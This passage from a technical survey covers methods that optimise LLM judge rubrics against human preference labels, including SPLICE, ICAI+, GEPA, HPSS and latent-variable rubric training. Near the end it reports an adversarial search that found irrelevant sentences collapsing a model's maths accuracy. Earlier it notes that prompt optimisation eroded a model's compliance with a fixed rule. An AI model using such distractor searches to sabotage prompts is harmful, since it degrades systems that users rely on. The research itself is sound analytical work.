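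A critique has something like a direction. For example, "The criterion rewards detail even when the user wants a brief answer" implies that detail should get less weight. But it doesn't specify how much less, and both edits in the table are consistent with it. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that step size has no definition in the analogy. Pryzant and colleagues let the language model decide how large an edit to make. Requiring small edits wouldn't restore the guarantee either, since a one-word edit can reverse a criterion.

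Critiques can't be averaged either. If one batch of errors yields "too long" and the next yields "too short", the two sentences have no midpoint, so software that "adds" critiques joins them end to end. As a substitute for averaging, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, showed the proposer the last five critiques and the gain in score that followed each. Across 19 matched comparisons on three benchmarks, this had no effect they could distinguish from noise. On the one task where they lengthened the window to ten critiques, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points.

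Melcer and colleagues also tested the analogy. If critiques work like gradients, critiques based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with unfamiliar operators, and in some runs they replaced the correct answers in the training data with incorrect ones. Test performance did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. Their explanation is that the optimised prompts rarely draw on any particular question and mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown", which is useful even when the training answers are wrong.

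The result is less certain when the method keeps an edit only if it improves a validation score, as a search for criteria would. Melcer and colleagues ran each configuration of this kind only five times, which gave them a 12% chance of detecting a large effect. They ran each configuration that accepted every edit 30 times, which gave them a 79% chance.

Wrong labels should also do more harm in preference data. A prompt for science questions can improve through better formatting alone, but a rubric should describe what people liked, and a wrong label is evidence for the wrong criterion. ICAI did produce criteria that favoured worse responses when given flipped AlpacaEval labels, but it did so by selecting criteria, not rewriting them. Running Melcer and colleagues' experiment on preference labels would be the equivalent test for rewriting.

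### What SPLICE can guarantee

Without a usable gradient, a rewriting method needs another reason to expect progress. In their paper on SPLICE, a prompt optimiser, Acharya and colleagues set out what can be proved about such progress. SPLICE divides a prompt into blocks and lets the user freeze some of them. In each round, a critique model describes what is failing and working in each editable block, and the proposer writes $k$ edited versions of each of the $W$ prompts in the beam. SPLICE scores the new versions on a separate validation set that the proposer never sees, then chooses the next beam from parents and children together. It can reserve places for prompts with different parents, so that one family doesn't fill the beam.

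The simplest guarantee is that the best validation score never falls. This holds for any proposer, even a random one, because SPLICE stores each prompt's score and keeps the prompt in the beam until better ones displace it. The guarantee covers only the stored score, and a prompt that scored well by luck keeps that score for as long as it stays in the beam.

Scoring the prompts afresh every round would remove that luck but lose the guarantee. Acharya and colleagues show that the beam's best true accuracy then falls by more than $\varepsilon$ in a given round with probability at most $\delta$, provided that each prompt is scored on at least

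$$n=\frac{c}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,\ln\frac{W(1+k)}{\delta}$$

examples, where $c$ is 1 if every prompt gets its own random examples. With four prompts, three edits of each and $\delta=0.05$, a limit of 20 percentage points requires 145 examples. By the same formula, a limit of 5 points requires about 2,300 and a limit of 1 point about 58,000. The formula is a worst-case bound, so fewer may do in practice. Still, most preference datasets in this field have only hundreds of labels to spare, and rewriting often changes accuracy by a point or two.

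Neither of these results says that the search will find anything better. For that, Acharya and colleagues have to assume a competent proposer: from any prompt that falls short of the best possible by at least $\varepsilon$, each edit must have at least some fixed probability $p^{*}>0$ of improving the score. If no prompt in a full beam is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the chance that a round produces at least one improvement is then at least

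$$1-(1-p^{*})^{Wk}.$$

With 12 edits per round, this is 93% if $p^{*}$ is 0.2 and 63% if it is 0.08. A stronger form of the assumption also bounds the number of rounds needed to get close to the best score.

They can't prove that a language model meets this condition, so they measured how often an edited prompt beat the one it came from. On a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, 92% of edits did so in the second round, but only 8% to 17% did by the fourth or fifth. On science questions, the second-round rate depended on the model following the prompt, from 71% for the strongest models to 21% for the weakest. These are averages over the prompts that the search visited, while the theorem depends on the worst case.

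The measurements are also noisy, so a rewrite that is no better than its parent will sometimes score higher by chance and count as an improvement. Parents that survive several rounds tend to have scores inflated by chance, which are harder to beat, so part of the decline may be due to these inflated scores rather than a shortage of good edits.

The guarantees in these proofs come from trying many edits and keeping the best, so they would also hold for a proposer that ignored the errors and just rephrased the prompt, as long as its edits sometimes helped. A critique contributes only if it raises the share of edits that are improvements.

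Acharya and colleagues also found that optimising one part of a prompt can make a model follow another part less often. They kept the wording of one rule fixed, which told the model to escalate any text mentioning a film, and optimised the rest of the prompt for accuracy alone, which rewarded breaking the rule. The model's compliance with the rule fell from 96.5% to 66.8%. Rewriting one criterion in a rubric could likewise change how a judge applies the others, so a rewrite that looks better by itself also needs testing within the whole rubric.

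### ICAI+: rewriting the middling criteria

Clifford and colleagues applied rewriting directly to preference labels in a method called ICAI+, which changes how ICAI builds its pool of candidates but not the later steps. The proposer writes criteria from labelled pairs as before, and the annotator model then tests each one on up to 100 training pairs, one at a time. To avoid testing poor criteria in full, ICAI+ with most of the models discards a criterion if its coverage is below 2% after 50 pairs, or if its accuracy is below 55% once it has cast more than four votes.

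Four or five votes are very few for that decision. A criterion that is right 65% of the time will get two or fewer of its first five votes right about 24% of the time, and ICAI+ would then discard it.

Each criterion with accuracy between 55% and 65% goes back to the proposer, along with a few pairs it gets wrong and a few it gets right. The proposer is prompted to work out when the criterion fails, add conditions or exceptions, and preserve the correct judgements. The rewritten criterion rejoins the pool and goes through the same tests. This continues until 50 criteria have passed, and greedy selection then picks 30 of them for the rubric.

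ICAI+ therefore asks for the diagnosis and the edit in a single request. Omitting a separate critique may do little harm, since Melcer and colleagues found the full sequence of critique steps significantly better than a single request only on logic puzzles, in the runs without validation.

The rewritten criteria tend to be longer and more conditional. One published rubric favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", much like the edit in the worked example. Some exceptions add little. Another criterion in the same rubric requires instructions to be accurate and practical, and its exception, that accuracy should come first when correctness matters most, largely repeats that requirement.

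Averaged over three datasets and six models, ICAI+ raised the coverage of individual selected criteria on test pairs from about 17% with ICAI to about 50%, and their accuracy from about 60% to 62%. But when a judge read the whole rubric and chose a response, it reproduced only slightly more of the test labels, 65.5% compared with 64.5% for ICAI.

That gain of one point is uneven:

| Dataset | Test pairs | ICAI | ICAI+ | Change |
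|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 128 | 64.9% | 68.0% | +3.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 400 | 60.5% | 60.6% | +0.2 |
| PRISM | 400 | 68.2% | 67.8% | −0.4 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from AlpacaEval, which has the smallest test set, and where 3.1 points amount to four pairs. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and model. The 95% interval for the average difference within combinations is about −0.3 to 2.2 points, so the true average gain could be zero. The gain was larger, about four points, when the criteria were applied by majority vote instead of by a judge. One likely reason is that a judge can use its own sense of quality to make up for vague or narrow criteria, so improving them makes less difference.

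Clifford and colleagues also tested whether rewriting improved the criteria or the gains came only from filtering. From each final pool they drew 12 criteria that had been rewritten and 12 that had passed the filter as first written, and built majority votes of ten criteria from each set. The rewritten ones reproduced significantly more labels. But they may have done better because they were broader to begin with. A first draft passes without rewriting if its measured accuracy is above 65%, and a narrow criterion with only a few votes can easily reach that by luck. A fairer comparison would have the proposer rephrase the same middling criteria without seeing any errors.

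### Critique against resampling

Instead of using a critique, the proposer can write more versions without feedback and keep the best, which is known as best-of-N sampling. This takes less compute per version because it skips collecting errors and generating critiques. ICAI+ used about 2,000 model calls per run to build its pool of criteria, compared with about 100 for ICAI, and some of ICAI+'s calls could have gone towards a larger pool.

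Pryzant and colleagues compared ProTeGi with undirected rewriting, matching the number of new prompts per candidate. ProTeGi scored 3.9% higher on average. Acharya and colleagues isolated the effect of the critique more cleanly on the film-review task by adding a critique to best-of-N sampling and changing nothing else. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points at each of the five sample sizes they tried, from 1 to 15. The confidence intervals overlap, so the main evidence for an effect is that accuracy rose at every sample size.

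Lee and colleagues found much larger effects in their molecule experiments. Their method, Feedback Descent, compares each new candidate with the best so far and records which is better, along with a written explanation. The proposer then receives all the explanations to date. They used the method to design molecules that bind to six proteins, with docking software as the evaluator, and then removed the feedback in stages.

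| Method | What the proposer sees | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | all earlier explanations | 9.91 |
| Better or worse only | the outcome of the latest comparison | 8.17 |
| Best-of-N | no feedback | 8.13 |
| TextGrad | feedback on the latest molecule | 7.89 |
| Shuffled feedback | explanations of other molecules | 7.81 |

Shuffled explanations did worse than none, so the content of the feedback mattered. But TextGrad scored below best-of-N even though its feedback was genuine. Lee and colleagues think TextGrad falls behind over long runs (1,000 steps here) because it doesn't use earlier feedback.

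Gains this large probably would not carry over to preference labels. The explanations in the molecule experiment contain facts that the proposer could not have worked out, such as docking results, chemical properties and similarities to known compounds. Preference labels come with no such facts, so a critique of a rubric is a language model's guess about why people chose as they did, based on the same texts and labels that the proposer could read directly. Lee and colleagues note that annotators could easily give brief reasons along with their choices. Critiques based on those reasons would add new information, although people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

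### A rubric for HelpSteer2

Acharya and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a search for criteria. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. SPLICE rewrote the rubric of a judge model that rates responses on the same five scales. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the people put the responses in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation over the five scales and six judge models.

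| Strategy | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Original hand-written rubric | 0.555 |
| Best of 1 sample | 0.476 |
| Best of 3 | 0.506 |
| Best of 5 | 0.546 |
| Best of 10 | 0.484 |
| Best of 15 | 0.518 |
| Greedy (one rubric, repeatedly rewritten) | 0.610 |
| Beam search | 0.673 |
| Beam search that can keep parents | 0.674 |

All three iterative strategies beat the original rubric, and best-of-N sampling made it worse. Acharya and colleagues conclude that, on this task, sampling up to 15 rewrites can't replace critique and selection. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the critique. Best-of-N had no critique, but it also ran for only one round and had to discard the original rubric, even if every rewrite was worse. Keeping the original as an option would have guaranteed a score of at least 0.555. The iterative strategies probably also had more rewrites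 to choose from. In the runs on science questions with the strongest models, beam search tried between 61 and 97 prompts, and the version that keeps parents tried about 40.

The scores come from the same 400 examples that SPLICE used to choose between rubrics, which inflates the score of every strategy, especially those that compared many rubrics. The scores also vary from run to run, as the best-of-N results show. The best of 10 samples scored 0.06 lower than the best of 5, although on average it should score at least as high. Beam search beat the highest best-of-N score by about twice that much, so its lead is probably real, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

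Acharya and colleagues also describe the optimised rubric. Under its "default high" clauses, the judge started from a high score. To give a 3, the judge had to name a specific claim that was clearly wrong and central to the answer; otherwise it had to give a 4. A four-step decision procedure replaced the original descriptions of each score. Complexity and verbosity were marked "descriptive only", so that low ratings on them would not reduce the overall score. The rubric also added two separate ways to reach the top overall score.

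Acharya and colleagues interpret the "default high" clauses as a guard against judges that systematically mark too low. But raising every rating by the same amount would leave the order of the responses, and therefore the rank correlation, unchanged. The clauses can only have improved the correlation by raising some responses relative to others, for instance by stopping the judge from penalising minor faults that people overlooked.

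The rules about the overall score are harder to credit to the search. The judge gave an overall score and scores on five separate scales, but the measure covered only the five scales. A rule about the overall score could therefore affect the result only by changing how the judge rated the other scales. The proposer may have added such a rule because it sounded sensible, and the rule may then have survived because the rest of the rubric scored well. Acharya and colleagues didn't remove the instructions one at a time, so we can't tell which of them brought the judge closer to the human ratings.

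## Evolutionary search over populations of criteria

ProTeGi keeps four prompts from round to round and ranks them by average score. A beam ranked this way tends to fill with close variants of the current best prompt. If the labels reflect more than one standard, the search may then drop a rubric that captures the less common standard before using it. Evolutionary methods try to keep a more varied set of rubrics, and some also combine them.

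Evolutionary search takes its vocabulary from genetic algorithms. The *population* is the set of rubrics that the search holds at one time. *Mutation* changes one rubric into a new one, and *crossover* combines two. A rubric's *fitness* is its score, which for preference labels is its reconstruction accuracy. *Selection* is the choice of which rubrics survive and which become parents, and a *lineage* is a rubric together with its descendants.

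### Mutation and crossover of text

A traditional genetic algorithm stores each candidate as a string of symbols. It mutates a string by changing symbols at random and crosses two strings by joining the front of one to the back of the other. Doing this to English sentences mostly produces nonsense, so the proposer makes the changes instead. This table shows a mutation and a crossover of two invented rubrics.

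| Rubric | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | Select the response that gives more detail. | Select the response with the friendlier tone. |
| Parent 2 | Select the response that keeps to the length the user asked for. | Select the response that admits what it doesn't know. |
| Mutation of parent 1 | Select the response that gives more detail about what the user asked. | Select the response with the friendlier tone. |
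| Crossover of both | Select the response that gives more detail, within any length the user asked for. | Select the response that admits what it doesn't know. |

Detail and requested length conflict when a user wants one sentence, and the proposer resolved this conflict in the crossover by making length a limit on detail. Copying a line from each parent would have left the conflict for the executor to resolve. The new rubric still needs testing against the labels, like any other candidate.

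*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to prompts in general. It used a language model to carry out the steps of two established methods, the genetic algorithm and differential evolution. Differential evolution normally works on numbers and builds a candidate by adding the difference between two others to a third. Prompts can't be subtracted, so the language model has to interpret the "difference" between them. Across 31 datasets, the evolved prompts beat hand-written ones and those from earlier automatic methods.

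*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for making mutations. Each member of its population typically contains two task prompts and a "mutation-prompt", which tells the language model how to rewrite them. A mutation-prompt that produces good task prompts can therefore spread along with them. The tests covered arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, where answers are right or wrong. One evolved prompt for mathematics began "Show all your working."

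### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined evolution with written critiques of errors. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and Agrawal and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. GEPA can optimise systems that contain several prompts. For a judge whose only prompt is a rubric, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the labelled pairs into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting rubric on the selection set.
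2. Choose a parent from the pool of rubrics.
3. Run the judge with the parent rubric on a small random batch of feedback pairs, called a minibatch, and record its reasoning, its verdicts and the correct labels.
4. Give these records to a language model, which works out how the rubric led to each success or failure and rewrites it.
5. Run the judge with the new rubric on the same minibatch, and discard the rubric if the average score hasn't risen.
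6. Otherwise, add the rubric to the pool and score it on every pair in the selection set.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the budget runs out, then return the rubric with the highest average on the selection set.

The minibatch test filters edits using little compute, since an edit that doesn't help on the pairs that prompted it probably isn't worth testing on hundreds more. GEPA still uses most of its budget to score the rubrics that pass.

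The record of the judge's reasoning, called a *trace*, gives the proposer more information than a wrong verdict alone. If the judge wrote that response A wins because it is longer and therefore more detailed, the proposer can see that the detail criterion needs revising. GEPA can also use text from the evaluator, such as compiler error messages. Where human graders have explained their ratings, Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding those explanations too.

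Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition mathematics, instruction following and questions that require several searches. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 59.1 for TextGrad. Prompts evolved with the smaller Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score, to 62.0, which means that much of what the search found was not specific to one model. But none of the six tasks measures agreement with human preferences.

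### Selection from a Pareto frontier

In step 2, GEPA chooses a parent based on which pairs each rubric gets right as well as how many. In this example, three rubrics have been scored on four pairs.

| Pair | Rubric A | Rubric B | Rubric C | Best on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | A and B |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | A and B |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | A |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | C |
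| Mean accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% | |

A search that keeps the two rubrics with the highest mean accuracy keeps A and B. But B is right only on pairs where A is also right, and only C is right on pair 4.

One rubric *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every pair and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of rubrics that no other rubric dominates. A dominates B, but no rubric dominates A or C, so the frontier consists of A and C. GEPA picks a parent at random from the frontier, and each rubric's probability is proportional to the number of pairs on which it has the best score. A is best on three pairs and C on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4.

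This matters when annotators hold different standards. Suppose the annotators of pairs 1–3 liked detail and the annotator of pair 4 liked brevity, while rubric A favours detail and rubric C favours brevity. Ranking by mean accuracy discards C, the only rubric that describes the fourth annotator. The frontier keeps C as a possible parent, so the search may find when brevity wins. If the user asked for a one-line answer in pair 4 but not in the others, a rubric that favours detail unless the user asks for brevity would get all four pairs right.

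Sometimes the standard depends only on the annotator, not on the prompt or the responses. Then no single rubric can satisfy both groups, and the useful result is the whole frontier, with a separate rubric for each group. GEPA returns only the rubric with the highest average, which here is A, so a researcher would have to examine the frontier and check whether C's successes come from the same annotators. This check is necessary in any case, because an annotator who clicked the wrong button on pair 4 would also put C on the frontier.

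The frontier removes fewer rubrics as the number of pairs grows. Suppose rubric A is right on 75% of pairs, rubric B is right on 50%, and their errors are independent. B survives if it gets even one pair right that A gets wrong, which has a 12.5% chance of happening on each pair. A dominates B about 52% of the time with four pairs, 3% with 26, and about once in 600,000 times with 100. Real rubrics tend to fail on the same hard pairs, so domination is more common than these figures suggest, but a large selection set will still leave most rubrics on the frontier.

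For right-or-wrong labels, GEPA's choice of parent is then close to random sampling weighted by accuracy. Unusual rubrics still have a chance of being chosen, unlike in a beam search, but GEPA no longer favours C over B as it did in the small example. One possible remedy is to average the scores within groups of pairs, such as all the pairs from one annotator, and build the frontier from the group averages. C would then stay on the frontier because it is the best rubric for one annotator.

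### Merging two lineages

GEPA has an optional form of crossover called Merge. In a system with several prompts, one lineage may have improved the prompt for generating search queries while another has improved the prompt for generating the final answer. Merge builds a new candidate from the better version of each. Over the six tasks, it increased GPT-4.1 Mini's average gain from 12.2 points to 13.3 but reduced Qwen3 8B's from 9.6 to 7.2. Most of Qwen3 8B's drop came from the instruction-following task, where its score fell from 38.6 to 28.2.

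Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and to how they divided the budget between mutation and merging, since they used the same settings for both models. They think merging should wait until the search has produced lineages different enough to be worth combining. This is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

A judge with a single rubric has only one prompt, so Merge would have nothing to swap. Merge could work if each criterion had its own prompt and its own call to the judge, but this would require more calls per pair. Otherwise, the search needs a crossover like the one in the first table, where the proposer reads two rubrics and writes a third.

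### Evolving a judge's prompt against labels

Several groups have applied these methods to a judge's prompt, using agreement with labels as the fitness. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) searches over the components of the prompt. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) evolves a rubric with a method called RubricForge. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) updates a judge repeatedly as new ratings arrive. *Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) uses GEPA to tune a judge for a grocery-shopping assistant at the delivery company DoorDash.

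| Search | Labels | Test data | Starting prompt | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSS, pairs | Human choices between two responses | Half of 2,458 pairs | 72.5% agreement | 80.5% |
| HPSS, ratings | Human ratings of summaries, dialogue, stories and descriptions | Half of 5,072 texts | 0.43 correlation | 0.54 |
| RubricForge | Task success, checked by software | 62 records | 72.6% agreement | 77.4% |
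| PromptOps, with GEPA | Human ratings, averaged over three scales | Three streams of 500 turns | Error of about 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Grocery judge | Human reviewers' pass-or-fail checks | Not reported | 88.5% agreement | 93.5% |

Only the first row uses preference labels, and its search couldn't produce new criteria. HPSS chooses from a fixed menu for each of eight parts of the prompt, such as the scoring scale, the number of worked examples and the order of the sections. In the pairwise experiment, the only options for the criteria were to use ones written by people or to use none. The gain therefore comes from presenting the task better to the judge, and is not evidence that evolutionary search can discover why people chose as they did.

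The gain also varied across the three datasets the pairs came from. Agreement rose from 61.9% to 77.8% on LLMBar, from 79.2% to 84.7% on Auto-J and from 76.5% to 78.9% on MT-Bench. Many of LLMBar's pairs include a response that researchers designed to look good while departing from the instructions, so its labels reflect correctness more than taste. The best competing search, which adjusted the prompt one part at a time, averaged 79.1%, only 1.4 points below HPSS.

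In the rating experiments, the menu also allowed the judge to write its own criteria. Wen and colleagues estimated how much each option helped on average. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the best and worst options for criteria differed by 1.4 points, while the best and worst ways of handling a reference answer differed by 22. Criteria that the judge wrote without labels were slightly worse than none. For dialogue coherence, the best prompt that HPSS found contained no criteria.

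So a judge's agreement with people can improve a lot for reasons unrelated to what those people value. A search for criteria should therefore settle the prompt format first and keep it fixed. Otherwise, the search might credit a rewritten rubric with an improvement that came from moving the instructions to the top.

RubricForge writes criteria, but its labels record facts rather than preferences. Quinn and colleagues collected records of a language model acting as a customer-service agent for shops and airlines, and software checked the final state of the database to see whether the agent had succeeded. They used 85 records to rewrite the rubric, 26 to choose between versions and 62 for the test. The small model Qwen2.5-7B was both the agent and the judge. The search started from a hand-written general rubric, which was also the baseline.

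The evolved rubric judged 48 of the 62 test records correctly, compared with 45 for the baseline. A judge that always answered "fail" would have got 52. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the difference from the baseline isn't statistically significant. The test could not have found a significant difference, because the two judges disagreed on only three records, and three disagreements would all favour the same judge a quarter of the time by chance. Quinn and colleagues nevertheless attribute the result to a genuine near-tie rather than a weak test.

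Quinn and colleagues put more weight on false passes, where the judge approves a failed task. These fell from 9 to 6 of the 52 failures, a reduction of a third, although their abstract says "roughly half". In one of the three records that changed, an airline booking was rejected because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that it had gone through. The baseline judge accepted this false claim, but the judge with the evolved rubric caught it.

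The evolved rubric may only have made the judge stricter. The judge passed 8 records with the evolved rubric and 11 with the baseline, including the same 2 of the 10 real successes each time. Failing three of the baseline's 11 passes at random would remove only false passes about half the time. In a shopping task from another benchmark, the judge gave 22 false passes on 47 failures with the evolved rubric and 23 with the baseline.

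Kleinkop and colleagues used human ratings of German and English chatbot conversations with online shoppers. People rated each turn from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge had to predict the average of the three. The judge rated 500 turns in order, and the search could use only the turns already rated, so the judge was always tested on turns the search had not yet used. The search updated the prompt six times. In the streams summarised in the table, the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

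The change removed most of GEPA's benefit. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, its error was 53% lower than the starting prompt's just before the change, 1% lower just after, and 16% lower at the end. A simpler method called Rubric Synthesis did about as well. In each update, a stronger model writes six new rubrics from scratch and six revisions of the current one, and the method keeps the best of the thirteen, counting the current one. The error of its medium-sized version was 58% lower than the starting prompt's before the change, 12% higher just after, and 25% lower at the end.

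Over the whole stream, the median error was 0.55 for GEPA and 0.53 for Rubric Synthesis. Kleinkop and colleagues give GEPA's error as 0.59 in a second table that should contain the same result, and each figure comes from only three runs. These results therefore can't show which method is better, but they show that an evolved prompt can beat a fixed one at predicting human ratings not used in the search.

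The grocery result is harder to interpret. Herrera and colleagues report in their text that agreement with human reviewers rose from 84.1% to 91.4%, but their table shows a rise from 88.5% to 93.5%. The table's totals match its breakdown by category. Herrera and colleagues don't say how many conversations the reviewers labelled, or whether they kept any out of the search.

### Collapse onto one lineage

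A population can lose its variety even if it stays the same size. Suppose the best rubric scores 75% and a very different one scores 70%. If an edit adds three points to either, the results score 78% and 73%, so ranking by average score keeps favouring descendants of the best rubric. After a few rounds, the population may consist of one rubric in several wordings. For preference labels, that could mean several versions of "give specific examples" and no criterion about tone.

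Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the selection rule can prevent this. They ran GEPA on four of their tasks with Qwen3 8B and changed only how it selected parents.

| How the search chose parents | Average score |
|---|---|
| No search | 48.8 |
| Always the best prompt so far | 54.9 |
| Beam of four | 54.0 |
| Pareto frontier | 61.3 |

The frontier gave the best score on all four tasks. When the search always used the best prompt so far, it typically found one improvement early and then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it. On the instruction-following task, this rule ended with a score of 30.4, below the starting prompt's 36.9. Keeping a beam of four prompts didn't help, which suggests that variety matters more than the number of prompts. The frontier may help less with preference labels, because noisy labels will also keep some poor rubrics on it.

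HPSS keeps its population varied through its mutations. Most of them change one part of the prompt, favouring options that have helped before or that the search has rarely tried. About one in five jumps to the untested combination predicted to score best, even if it is far from anything in the population. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, the average correlation with human ratings over the five datasets was 0.51. It fell to 0.49 without the jumps and to 0.48 when mutations were purely random. A greedy search that made random changes and kept only one prompt reached 0.47. In this comparison, HPSS gained more from choosing its mutations well than from keeping five prompts instead of one.

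RubricForge may have less protection than its use of GEPA suggests. Quinn and colleagues say that they reuse GEPA's optimiser unchanged, but in their published algorithm a new rubric enters the pool only if its average agreement is at least as high as the best so far. That rule would reject rubric C in the four-pair example. The pool for the customer-service task grew to six rubrics, but under this rule they could all be refinements of the same idea.

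PromptOps loses variety between updates because each update starts from one prompt and produces one prompt for the next, so any unusual rubric that GEPA kept on its frontier is lost when the update ends. Such a rubric might have been useful after turn 214, when the mix of ratings changed and the winning prompt lost its advantage. Carrying the whole frontier from one update to the next would test whether keeping these rubrics helps, with little overhead.

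### Growing length

Evolved prompts also tend to get longer. In one of GEPA's tasks, the prompt started as a single line asking for a search query and ended up filling most of a page, with sections on the purpose of the query, lessons from earlier attempts and a practical strategy. The grocery judge kept its five original checks and gained 15 rules. Some are general, such as judging only what happened in the conversation. Others seem to come from single errors, such as a rule that pre-inflated balloons must be explicitly described as "inflated" and another that a whole cake isn't a slice.

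GEPA encourages this growth because it adds a new prompt to the pool only if the prompt scores higher than its parent on the minibatch. Deleting a useless sentence usually leaves the score unchanged, so GEPA rejects the shorter version, but it accepts an added sentence that fixes one error. RubricForge accepts ties, so it could admit a shorter rubric that is equally accurate. But its proposer is told to correct errors, not to shorten the text, so it may rarely propose a shorter rubric.

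Extra text makes a rubric a poorer summary and can also do direct harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for additions to a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics without removing any necessary information. Sentences about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, placed around a formatting instruction, cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied the answer placeholder instead of giving an answer. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, so an ordinary redundant criterion is unlikely to do as much damage.

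Agrawal and colleagues emphasise that GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, a rival optimiser. MIPROv2 adds worked examples to its prompts, which take up a lot of space, so the comparison shows that instructions are more compact than examples. It does not show that GEPA's instructions stop growing.

HPSS avoids runaway growth because it can only choose from its menu, but for the same reason it can't find a new criterion. A search that writes its own criteria could limit their number, as Inverse Constitutional AI does, although a proposer can get around this by packing several exceptions into one sentence. A word limit would be stricter. The search could also treat length as a second objective, so that one rubric dominates another if it is right on the same pairs in fewer words. It would then favor deletions that don't reduce accuracy.

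## Training a rubric generator with the rubric as a latent variable

A search for criteria produces one rubric, which a judge applies to every prompt. A recipe, a proof and a poem call for different standards, so that rubric has to be either vague or long. The alternative is to train a rubric generator, a language model that writes a new rubric for each prompt. Nobody recorded which standard each annotator had in mind, so the generator has no correct rubrics to copy. Several recent methods therefore treat the rubric as a *latent variable*, an unobserved cause that has to explain the observed preference label.

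### The model and its lower bound

Write $x$ for a prompt, $a$ and $b$ for the two responses, $o$ for the label and $r$ for a rubric. The generator writes rubric $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$, and a judge using that rubric reproduces the label with probability $p(o \mid x,a,b,r)$. The probability of the label is a sum over all the rubrics that the generator might have written:

$$p(o \mid x,a,b)=\sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,a,b,r).$$

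The generator receives only the prompt. If it also received the responses, it could write a rubric that just describes one of them, leaving the judge nothing to decide.

For the prompt "How do I poach an egg?", people preferred the longer response. Suppose the generator writes one of two rubrics, each with probability 0.5. The judge reproduces the human label with probability 0.9 when given rubric A, which favours detail, and 0.2 when given rubric B, which favours brevity. The label's overall probability is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55$.

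A real generator can write far too many rubrics to add up. The usual remedy is to maximise a lower bound on the logarithm of the sum. For any distribution $q(r)$ over rubrics,

$$\log p(o \mid x,a,b)=\log\sum_r q(r)\,\frac{p(r \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,a,b,r)}{q(r)}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(o \mid x,a,b,r)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid x)\big).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The first term on the right is high when $q$ favours rubrics that make the label probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving away from $p(r \mid x)$, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. For the poached egg, the true value is $\log 0.55=-0.60$, and three choices of $q$ give these bounds:

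| Probability that $q$ gives rubric A | Expected log-probability of the label | KL penalty | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.86 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 100% | −0.11 | 0.69 | −0.80 |
| 82% | −0.38 | 0.22 | −0.60 |

The last row reaches the true value because 82% is the *posterior* probability of rubric A, meaning its probability once we know the label. Rubric A and a correct verdict occur together 45% of the time, and rubric B and a correct verdict 10% of the time, so rubric A accounts for 45/55, or 82%, of the correct verdicts.

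### The gradient changes weights, not words

Let $q_\phi(r \mid x)$ be a generator with weights $\phi$, and let $R(r)$ be the reward for a rubric, such as the log-probability of the label under it. The expected reward is $\sum_r q_\phi(r \mid x)R(r)$, in which only $q_\phi$ depends on the weights. Since $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\log q$,

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q_\phi}[R(r)]=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim q_\phi}\big[R(r)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(r \mid x)\big].$$

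This is the *score-function gradient*, also called the policy gradient. (Here "score" means the derivative of a log-probability, not a judge's score.) We estimate it by sampling a rubric and running the judge with it, then adjust the weights to make that rubric more probable in proportion to its reward.

The only derivative in the formula is that of the generator's log-probability for its own text, which is a smooth function of the generator's weights. No derivative is needed with respect to the rubric's words or through the judge, so the judge can run on a company's server and return only verdicts, as in a gradient-free search. Both methods write and test text in a loop, but a search keeps the best text, while training uses the results to update the weights and then discards the text.

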